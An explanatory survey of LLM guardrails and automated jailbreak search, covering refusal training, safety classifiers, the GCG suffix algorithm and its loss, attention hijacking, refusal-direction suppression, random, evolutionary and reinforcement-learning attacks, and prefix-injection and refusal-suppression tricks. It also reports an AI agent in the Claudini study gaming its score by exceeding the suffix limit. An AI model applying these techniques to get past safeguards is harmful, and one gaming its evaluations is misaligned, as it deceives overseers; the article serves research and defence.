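# Can language model guardrails withstand users who search for adversarial token sequences?

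## What guardrails are and what it means for them to be robust

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini prohibit their models from giving some kinds of response, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Guardrails are the measures that enforce these prohibitions. Developers build some into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others are filters that check what users send and what the model writes back. Some users look for inputs that get past both, by hand or with programs that try thousands of candidates.

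Researchers disagree about how well guardrails can withstand users who search for adversarial token sequences. Some think perfect enforcement is unrealistic for any system that accepts arbitrary text. Others think developers can make guardrails strong enough to stop the attacks that matter, and still others would put most of the protection outside the model. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "robust", which researchers use in at least three ways.

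### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write tokens. Google's online course *Introduction to Large Language Models* defines a token as a word, a part of a word or a single character. Developers often build the vocabulary, the list of tokens, with byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture slides describe. It starts from the single characters in a collection of documents, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary has the desired size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Because the single characters stay in the vocabulary, a user can submit almost any string, including strings that no person would write.

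From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to an input x is the product of these steps:

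P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The input x appears in every factor, so a few extra tokens anywhere in it, even meaningless ones, can shift the probability of every token that follows. A refusal is one possible response among many, likely after some inputs and unlikely after others. A response's first words matter most because the later tokens depend on them, so a refusal becomes much less likely after an opening that agrees to help.

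Chat services put the developer's instructions in the same sequence as the user's text. These instructions, called the system prompt, set the model's role and rules and come before whatever the user types. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many security weaknesses of language models to this use of one channel for both instructions and data. It compares the arrangement to SQL injection, an old flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a web form. A rule in the system prompt influences the response the same way the user's words do, by shifting probabilities.

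### The layers a request passes through

After first training a model on very large amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses and on human judgements about which of several responses is better. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline prohibited requests. It adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's probabilities, so that refusals become likely after such requests. The model can still retain the underlying knowledge, which attackers try to extract.

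Safety classifiers form the outer layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from two of them. An input classifier scores the user's whole prompt for harmfulness. After each token the model writes, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the software cuts the response off once that estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and restricted topics. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is a permitted topic and purifying restricted chemicals is a restricted one.

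A lower threshold stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for one comparison so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

Suppose a developer prohibits recipes for lemon cake. When a user asks for one outright, the input classifier scores the request above a threshold, and the software blocks it before the model writes anything. The user then asks more vaguely for the yellow dessert that grandmothers bake. This request scores below the threshold and reaches the model, which may still decline because of its refusal training. If the model starts to answer, the output classifier scores the response as it is written. A line about beating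 butter with sugar scores low because it fits many permitted recipes. A line about the zest of two lemons raises the score above the threshold, and the software stops the response, but it cannot take back the part of the recipe already on the user's screen.

If the user and the model agree on a code word for "lemon", an output classifier that reads only the response does not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers used substitutions of this kind against the earlier two-classifier design. Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request, so its input includes the agreement about the code word. They also describe a detector that needs less computation, the linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while processing the text and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

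Developers combine such layers so that one can stop attacks another misses, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker can shape a single input to pass every layer, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detection model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. If all three layers miss the same tenth of attacks, together they stop no more than one layer would.

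Guardrails can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. In Anthropic's first large test, one participant appeared to have broken the system completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a prohibited response past the guardrails. A wording that obtains the lemon cake recipe and nothing else is still a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, here any forbidden dessert. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they worry most about non-experts who want to carry out a dangerous scientific process. These people cannot check whether an answer is correct and need detailed help with many separate steps, so a single answer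 would not help them much.

Testing requires a more exact definition. In tests of Anthropic's newer systems, red-teamers (authorised attackers whose attempts help a developer measure or improve a system) had to find one technique that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earned on the same marking scheme. A different cut-off would have given a different number of jailbreaks. Many other studies report an attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests on which an attack obtains the prohibited response. A "universal" attack is one that works across different requests, not necessarily across different models. An attack developed on one model is said to transfer if it also works on another.

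In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the user's assistant reads them and does something the user never asked for, such as sending private files to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whether the attacker defeats the model designer's intent, as in a jailbreak, or the user's, as in a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, calling the third-party case "indirect" prompt injection and some attacks by users "direct" prompt injection.

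Both kinds of attack exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and many of the same search methods work for both. The defenses overlap less. A developer can limit the damage from a hijacked assistant by restricting its actions, for instance by requiring the user's consent before it sends anything. Such restrictions do little against a jailbreak, because the attacker wants the text of the response itself.

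### Adversarial examples

Research on jailbreaks grew out of earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system misjudges them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks.

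Image classifiers are the standard case. The classifier turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each label, say "cat" or "dog". Someone who has the classifier's weights can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much a slight change would increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method, an early and very cheap attack, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the error larger:

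x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y the correct label and L the error. Each pixel changes too little to notice, but there are many thousands of pixels and all the changes increase the error. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier outputs "dog". The method also works on physical objects. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames.

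An adversarial suffix is the counterpart for language models: a token sequence, often meaningless to people, that the attacker appends to a request to defeat refusal. Text is harder to search than images because a token can't be adjusted slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. It can only be swapped for another token, and a gradient gives only a rough hint about which swap to make. But the attacker has more freedom than with images, because the altered input does not have to look normal to anyone. Human skill also matters more. Nasr and colleagues observe that simple algorithms broke defences for image classifiers far better than people could, while human experts still routinely outdo automated attacks on language models.

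### What the attacker can see

Every search, by a person or a program, needs a way to tell whether the last change helped. The available methods therefore depend largely on how much the attacker can see.

| Access | What the attacker receives | How the attacker judges a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | The model's parameters and internal activity | Computes gradients, which suggest good changes in advance |
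| Scores | Probabilities of tokens, or a classifier's confidence | Compares the numbers before and after |
| Text only | The finished response | Reads it, or has another model grade it |
| A flag only | Whether the guardrail blocked the exchange | Has one yes or no per attempt |

The last three rows are all forms of black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Scores give an attacker more to work with than text alone. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.95. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both times and learn nothing. If the interface shows log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, the attacker can see the improvement at once and build on it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues,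 describes an automated attack that needs only the single bit per query available in the bottom row.

People who download a model with public weights have the most access, but they have little need for a jailbreak because they can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. These models matter here mainly because an attacker can use their gradients to search for an adversarial sequence, then try it on a closed service in the hope that it works there too.

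### Three meanings of "robust"

Strict robustness means that no successful sequence exists, i.e. that for every input up to the maximum length, the probability of a prohibited response stays below some small limit. The limit can't be zero because a model that draws its tokens at random gives a tiny probability to almost any response. Testing alone cannot establish strict robustness, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. The claim needs a mathematical proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim strict robustness for their own system, and write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

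A guardrail is robust within a budget if an attacker with a stated level of access, and a stated amount of time, computing power and queries, cannot find a successful sequence. Cryptographers use a demanding version of this idea that covers every possible attacker within certain computational limits. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues object to claiming the prestige of cryptography for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

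Red-teaming gives weaker evidence than a cryptographic argument, since it shows only that certain people with certain tools did not succeed. For example, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one of the company's systems and found no universal jailbreak. According to Cunningham and colleagues, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

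Economic robustness means that finding a successful sequence takes more time, effort or money than the result is worth to the attacker. Whether this is true depends on the attacker and their alternatives, such as looking the answer up in a library. A developer can improve economic robustness without eliminating any successful sequences, for example by closing accounts that send too many suspicious requests.

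A system can fail the strict test and still pass the economic one. In the first trial of the exchange classifier, red-teamers sent about 226,000 queries to Claude Opus 4 with the classifier in place. Anthropic reports that they found one technique that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and that finding it took 100 hours. That one technique rules out strict robustness. The result is still consistent with a claim that the guardrail withstands up to 50 hours of effort, but not with a claim that it withstands 150.

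For the economic test, we can use an invented price of $50 per hour, which makes the jailbreak cost $5,000. A curious student would give up long before spending that much, so the system is robust against the student. A well-funded group that wants a weapon could easily afford it. If the first person to find the technique posts it online, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

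## How automated search finds adversarial token sequences

Until 2023, people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand. Researchers had tried to automate the search, but some reported that their programs could not reliably break models with refusal training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) then introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses an open model's weights to build an adversarial suffix one token swap at a time. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. More than 30 later algorithms build on GCG, and researchers still use it as a baseline for new attacks.

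### The objective

A search program needs a number that shows whether a suffix is getting closer to working. Counting successes is no use at the start, when every attempt ends in a refusal. GCG instead uses the probability that the response opens with agreement. For the lemon cake recipe from the previous section, the desired opening could be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁ … tₖ are the tokens of the opening, the program tries to minimise

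L(x) = −[log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability, so it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one.

If the three tokens of an opening have probabilities 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, its loss, using natural logarithms, is 6.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 7.8, and most of that comes from the first token. A swap that raises the first token's probability to 0.01 lowers the loss to 5.5, so the program keeps it, although the model would still begin with a different token 99 times in 100.

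Zou and colleagues considered two other objectives. One was an exact harmful response, but most requests have many adequate answers, and a suffix tied to one answer would be useless for other requests. The other was the single word "Sure", but a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would achieve that too, so they made the opening repeat the request. The model writes the rest of the response, and it usually continues an answer that has begun this way.

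### From gradients to token swaps

Ordinary gradient descent needs small adjustments, which tokens do not allow. An attacker with the model's weights could instead adjust the list of numbers that represents each token, but after a few steps the list would no longer match any token in the vocabulary, and rounding to the nearest one can undo the improvement. Two earlier algorithms, PEZ and GBDA, searched in a similar continuous space and then converted the result to tokens. Zou and colleagues tested whether a search could make Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, write 100 exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings, compared with 0% for both PEZ and GBDA.

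GCG uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to test. For each position in the suffix, the gradient provides an estimate of how the loss would change if each vocabulary token were placed there. The program keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of 20 positions, a shortlist of 5,120 swaps. Because the estimates are rough, the program draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered suffix to find the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process.

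In the standard setting, the program takes 500 of these steps for one 20-token suffix, which requires 500 gradient computations and 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations of the model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 2 million single swaps at each step, so testing them all instead of a shortlist would take a billion evaluations over the same 500 steps.

GCG closely resembles an older algorithm, AutoPrompt, but a small design difference had a large effect. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions at once. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG produced 88% of the exact strings on Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG produced 57% and AutoPrompt 3%.

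### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request. To find a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for several requests and looks for token swaps that lower the sum. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

A single suffix trained on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Any reasonable attempt to carry out the request counted as a success, a looser standard than the marking scheme in Anthropic's tests. Oddly, the shared suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes the program tailored to individual requests, which worked only 56% of the time. Later research partly explains this difference.

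### Transfer to the commercial models of 2023

To attack commercial services, Zou and colleagues trained suffixes on open models, summing the losses over several models and requests. They used Vicuna models and, for one suffix, also Guanaco models, another family of open chat models. The table gives the attack success rates over 388 requests.

| Model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
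|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked. For PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, the researchers also checked eight responses per attempt and counted a success if any of them complied. An attacker can also make several attempts, so this measure reflects a realistic threat, but it overstates how reliable any single suffix was.

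GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Zou and colleagues say their attacks likely succeeded on it partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer well from a model to others trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues also suspect that a content filter in Claude's chat interface made their attacks less successful there. They got one prohibited response out of Claude 2 by combining the suffix with a word game that replaced key terms in the request.

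More searching did not always help. During the run on four models, success against the commercial services rose for about the first half of the steps and then declined, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The suffix was becoming more specialised to the models that supplied the gradients. A little human effort helped a lot. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them through.

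Later results for plain GCG are much weaker. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, trained suffixes on Meta's Llama-3 and tested the best one on OpenAI's models with 50 new requests. It succeeded on 20% with GPT-3.5, 2% with GPT-4o and none with GPT-4. The source model, requests and judging method all differ from the 2023 experiment, so the decline has no single clear cause. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, also describe the transfer of gradient-based attacks as limited, and attribute this to unnecessary constraints in the search objective.

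### Why a meaningless suffix works

GCG's suffixes mostly look like nonsense, but Zou and colleagues found readable fragments in some, including one that roughly meant "begin with 'Sure'". Nothing in the algorithm favours readable text, so the search independently found part of a trick that people use. These fragments do not explain how the suffixes with no discernible meaning work.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the model's internal workings in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. Most language models are transformers, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention. Chat software inserts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the response. The model generates the first word of its response from its internal state at the last marker, so the information that reaches the markers strongly affects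 whether it refuses.

The researchers made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, training each on a single request. They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different groups of later tokens. The jailbreaks consistently failed when the researchers cut the connection to the markers, but only occasionally failed when they cut the connection to the response's opening words.

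The suffix does more than make the response open with "Sure". When the researchers wrote that opening into the response themselves, cutting the suffix's connection to the markers still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. They also ran the experiment in reverse on 300 pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same request. When they copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attempt into the failed one, most of the failed attempts succeeded.

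Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the last marker receives through attention. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including hand-written jailbreak instructions, and the harmful request's contribution shrank. The researchers call this hijacking. Little information about the request gets through when the model would normally begin a refusal, but the request is still in the input, so the model can use it for the rest of the response.

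Hijacking also helps explain why some suffixes are universal. Each suffix came from one request, but most worked on more than 2% of the other requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. More universal suffixes tended to dominate the markers more, with a rank correlation that peaked at 0.55 across the model's layers. The correlation persisted when the researchers looked only at prompts the model had refused, which suggests that hijacking is not just a by-product of successful attacks.

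A correlation of 0.55 leaves much unexplained, but two interventions suggest that hijacking contributes to the effect. In the first, the researchers changed GCG's loss to reward attention from the markers to the suffix. This raised the average suffix's success rate from 11.2% to 20.9% of requests on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. In the second, they weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the markers. This cut the success rate of a collection of GCG prompts on Gemma 2 from 60% to 9%, and lowered the model's scores on general tests by at most about two percentage points. All three models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The prompts also predated the countermeasure, so the test does not show how well a search tuned against it would work.

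### Suppressing refusal

Huang and colleagues explain universality through a pattern in the model's internal activity. At each layer, a model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers. In earlier research, Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. The model tends to refuse prompts whose states lie far along this direction. When researchers remove the component along this direction from the model's internal activity, the model often answers harmful requests it would otherwise decline.

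If a suffix happens to suppress this component, it should work for many requests, including ones not used in the search. Huang and colleagues tested for such suffixes by running GCG separately on 50 requests and trying every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, suffixes worked on the requests they were optimized for 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Fewer than one in ten suffixes worked this widely.

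Choosing the best of 50 suffixes on the same requests used for the test inflates the measured success rate. But selection can't explain the whole gap, because even a randomly chosen suffix did better across the whole set than suffixes did on the requests they were trained on. If GCG had found the best possible suffix for each request, no suffix borrowed from another request could have beaten it. The search must be stopping far short of the best suffixes, and its results vary widely with the random starting point and the choice of training request. A low success rate for GCG therefore reflects the limits of the search as much as the strength of the model's guardrails, and the 56% that tailored suffixes achieved on Llama-2 in 2023 was not an upper limit.

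Huang and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss for activity along the refusal direction. They also replaced the standard opening with what the model itself writes once that activity has been removed. On Llama-3, success on individual requests rose from 2% to 58%. One of the resulting suffixes, sent unchanged to OpenAI's models, worked on 22% of new requests with GPT-4o and 30% with GPT-4, compared with 2% and 0% for plain GCG. Combining the same loss with an evolutionary search raised the rate to 76% for GPT-4o. The attacks did not require gradients or token probabilities from the commercial models. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the results show that poor transfer in one experiment can result from a weak attack objective rather than a robust target model.

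The two accounts are compatible. If the suffix dominates what the markers receive, less information about the harmful request reaches where the refusal component would normally appear. Ben-Tov and colleagues make this connection but leave open how their measure relates to specific directions.

Refusal in many models also depends on more than a single direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction suppresses refusals in small models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. For Qwen 3 8B, the experimenters had to remove at least three directions before the model answered half of the harmful requests. In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), removing one direction from Llama-2-7B gave an attack success rate of 0%, while removing several gave 59%. A suffix that suppresses refusal in these models must therefore shift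 the model's internal state along more than one direction.

Another experiment, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), may help explain transfer. Researchers mapped one model's refusal direction into a model with a different architecture and removed it there. The second model then complied with many more harmful prompts, much as it did when they removed its own refusal direction. In one pair of models, the compliance rate was 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction. If models represent refusal in similar ways, a suffix that suppresses it in one has some chance of working on another. This evidence is indirect because the researchers edited the models' internal activity and did not test suffixes.

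### Search without gradients

Random search needs no gradients. The program changes a few tokens at random, keeps the change if some score improves, and repeats. The score can be the probability that the model outputs "Sure", if the interface shows it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* compares GCG with a random search attack by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues on HarmBench, a standard collection of prohibited requests. On Llama-3-8B, random search had a success rate of 91.2%, compared with 1.9% for GCG. On Qwen-7B, the rates were 82.4% for random search and 79.3% for GCG. The random search starts from a hand-written jailbreak prompt, so its results partly reflect human work. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that hand-written starting points help GCG as well, probably because they already draw the model's attention away from the request.

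Evolutionary search tests a population of prompts in each round, discards the weaker ones, and combines and alters the rest to produce new ones. AutoDAN, a well-known example, starts from a readable template and changes its wording, so its prompts need not look like gibberish. In one test in *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), evolving the template with AutoDAN raised the success rate from 4% to 87%. An attacker with access to the model's internal activity can also predict a refusal before the model finishes processing the prompt. Scoring prompts by these early signals roughly halved the search time on two small models without reducing the success rate.

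A third approach uses reinforcement learning to train another language model as the attacker. The attacker writes prompts and receives rewards based on the target's responses, and training adjusts its weights to make successful kinds of prompt more likely. This takes a lot of computation at first, but the trained attacker can then write new prompts without repeating the whole search. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) applies this method to attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation. Its attacker succeeded on an average of 90.8% of requests across three test sets against Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained to attack.

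In the same experiments, penalising the attacker for prompts that provoke refusals raised its success against Qwen2.5-7B from 87.8% to 90.8% but lowered its success against other models, as long runs did with GCG. An attacker who cannot train against the real target may do better to stop training on a substitute model early.

### Agents that design the search

In all these methods, a person designs the search algorithm and a computer runs it. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed the algorithms. The agents had to write programs that search for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. Each agent, in most runs Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 existing algorithms and a script that scored new ones under a fixed limit on computation. It proposed an algorithm, wrote the code, submitted it for testing, read the score and tried again, about a hundred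 times in a run.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers can use as a safety classifier. It reasons about a message under a written policy and then labels it safe or unsafe. The algorithms looked for a 30-token suffix that would make the model skip its reasoning and return "safe". The agent developed them on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm got 47.5% of these requests past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. An attacker would still have to overcome the refusal training of the model that the classifier protects.

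In a second experiment, the agent never saw the eventual target. It developed algorithms for making three small models output random sequences of tokens, a task that leaves no room for tricks based on meaning. The researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The task was to make the model print a particular word instead of answering a user's question. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest existing algorithm after automatic tuning. Although the algorithms carried over from the small models, they still needed Meta-SecAlign's weights to produce each suffix.

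The agents mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted their settings. Their newer ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as changing a few tokens at random and restarting from there. Access to earlier work made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on the random-token task to 0.12 when it had the full library of earlier methods, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access.

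Some of the apparent progress was also spurious. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying many random seeds. The loss on the training request fell sharply, but the gains disappeared on new requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 put the desired output into the input. This was a valid solution to the exercise, but it taught the researchers nothing about search. The shortcut also worked on unseen targets, so testing on new targets could not expose it. The researchers left it out of their main comparison and told the agent not to use it again. *Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. That seems fair because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs, though they also depended heavily on three years of human research.

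### Where gradient search stands

Nasr and colleagues, who compared several kinds of attack in October 2025, call current gradient methods for language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching in readable text instead. A small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour a great deal, so the gradient is a poor guide to what swapping a token will do. They also say that existing automated attacks are slow and expensive and need a lot of tuning. The HarmBench results are consistent with this assessment, since the same algorithm that reached 79.3% on Qwen-7B got 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B. Still, Nasr and colleagues' own gradient attack reached 96% against one of the defences they tested.

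*Claudini* gives a reason to expect gradient-based attacks to improve. The agents' algorithms used the same gradients as the older ones but performed much better, so part of GCG's weakness lay in its algorithm. Better gradient search matters most for models with public weights and for developers testing their own systems. It helps against a closed service only if the suffixes it finds transfer to that service's model, and *Claudini* did not test whether they do.

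For now, skilled people remain strong competition for any of these programs. On a selected set of tasks, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their red-teaming competition together solved every task. More than 500 people took part, so the result is weak evidence of how one person would compare with the program. But the people did better by the standard that matters to a developer, who has to withstand the best attempt anyone makes.

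## The view that perfect enforcement is unrealistic

Many researchers who attack language models doubt that guardrails will ever stop every attack. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, co-wrote the 2023 paper on GCG and runs the security start-up Gray Swan AI. He said in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time" and that determined people can bypass them, "sometimes without significant effort".

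Researchers in Italy got past the guardrails of 31 AI systems by writing prohibited requests as poetry. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said poetry was one example and nearly any change of style could work. A single successful poem rules out strict robustness, but it does not show how much effort an attacker needs. Most people who call perfect enforcement unrealistic mean that strict robustness is impossible. Some also doubt that guardrails can withstand the resources of a determined attacker, but few consider them useless.

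### More inputs than anyone can check

The open models that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2023 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different suffixes of 20 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion suffixes per second since the universe began would have covered fewer than one in 10⁶³ of them. Prompts can be thousands of tokens long, which allows far more combinations.

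The developer has to prevent prohibited responses on all of these inputs, because an attacker needs only one that works. If one suffix in a trillion worked, there would be 10⁷⁸ successful suffixes, and blocking each one after someone finds it would not noticeably reduce the total.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself mean that any of them work. Ciphers are secure partly because they have too many keys to check and an attacker who tries a wrong key learns nothing about how close it is to the right one. With a language model, an attacker can judge progress from gradients, probabilities or the wording of a partial refusal. GCG often finds a suffix that works after evaluating only a negligible share of the 10⁹⁰ possible ones.

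No test can cover every input. A mathematical proof could, but no developer has published one for a commercial chat model. Rejecting text that no person would write would block most of the 10⁹⁰ suffixes, but the poems would still get through.

### Rare failures and persistent attackers

Even a very low failure rate may not protect a model from someone who keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

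1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail fails on average once in 100,000 tries, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100,000 tries and a 95% chance within 300,000. To keep the attacker's chance over 100,000 tries down to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 10 million. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate was that low would take about 30 million independent tests without a failure.

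Real attempts are not independent, partly because some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of the time in its own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% could mean that every prompt succeeds about one time in 12, in which case sending any prompt a dozen times would probably work. It could also mean that about one prompt in 12 succeeds every time, in which case repeating a failed prompt would be pointless, but the attacker could reuse a successful one indefinitely. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI places around it.

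Attackers also learn from their failures. GCG's later suffixes are much more likely to work than its first. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of success for attackers who can learn this way, and overestimates it for those whose accounts the developer closes after 50 suspicious requests or whose technique the developer blocks halfway through the search. The 63% shows why robustness depends on the attacker's budget, since a failure rate means little without the number of tries an attacker can make, but it is not a forecast for any real system.

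In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the team had jailbroken every model it tested. Jailbreaking one model took about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies counts this as real progress but thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it", because his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved. The talk mentions models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it does not cover the newest systems.

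### What refusal training leaves open

The persistence calculation assumes that some inputs cause failures. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why such inputs would remain after refusal training.

They call one of these "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline prohibited requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for inputs on which they conflict. In a prefix injection, for example, the user asks the model to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless in itself and fine-tuning penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, as it is after the openings that GCG aims for. Another kind of attack, refusal suppression, exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions by telling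 it not to use the usual wordings of a refusal.

A harmless-sounding purpose can have a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts requests framed as research or education among the attacks that exploit competing objectives. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers at the University of Technology Sydney called their request a "simulation" and got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with images and hashtags.

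A developer can give refusal more weight in training, but the model will then decline more harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be strictly robust but useless. A separate safety classifier largely avoids this conflict because it does not also have to answer requests. Classifiers are still vulnerable to attack, as *Claudini* showed with GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Still, competing objectives are a stronger reason to doubt refusal training than to doubt a system that also has classifiers.

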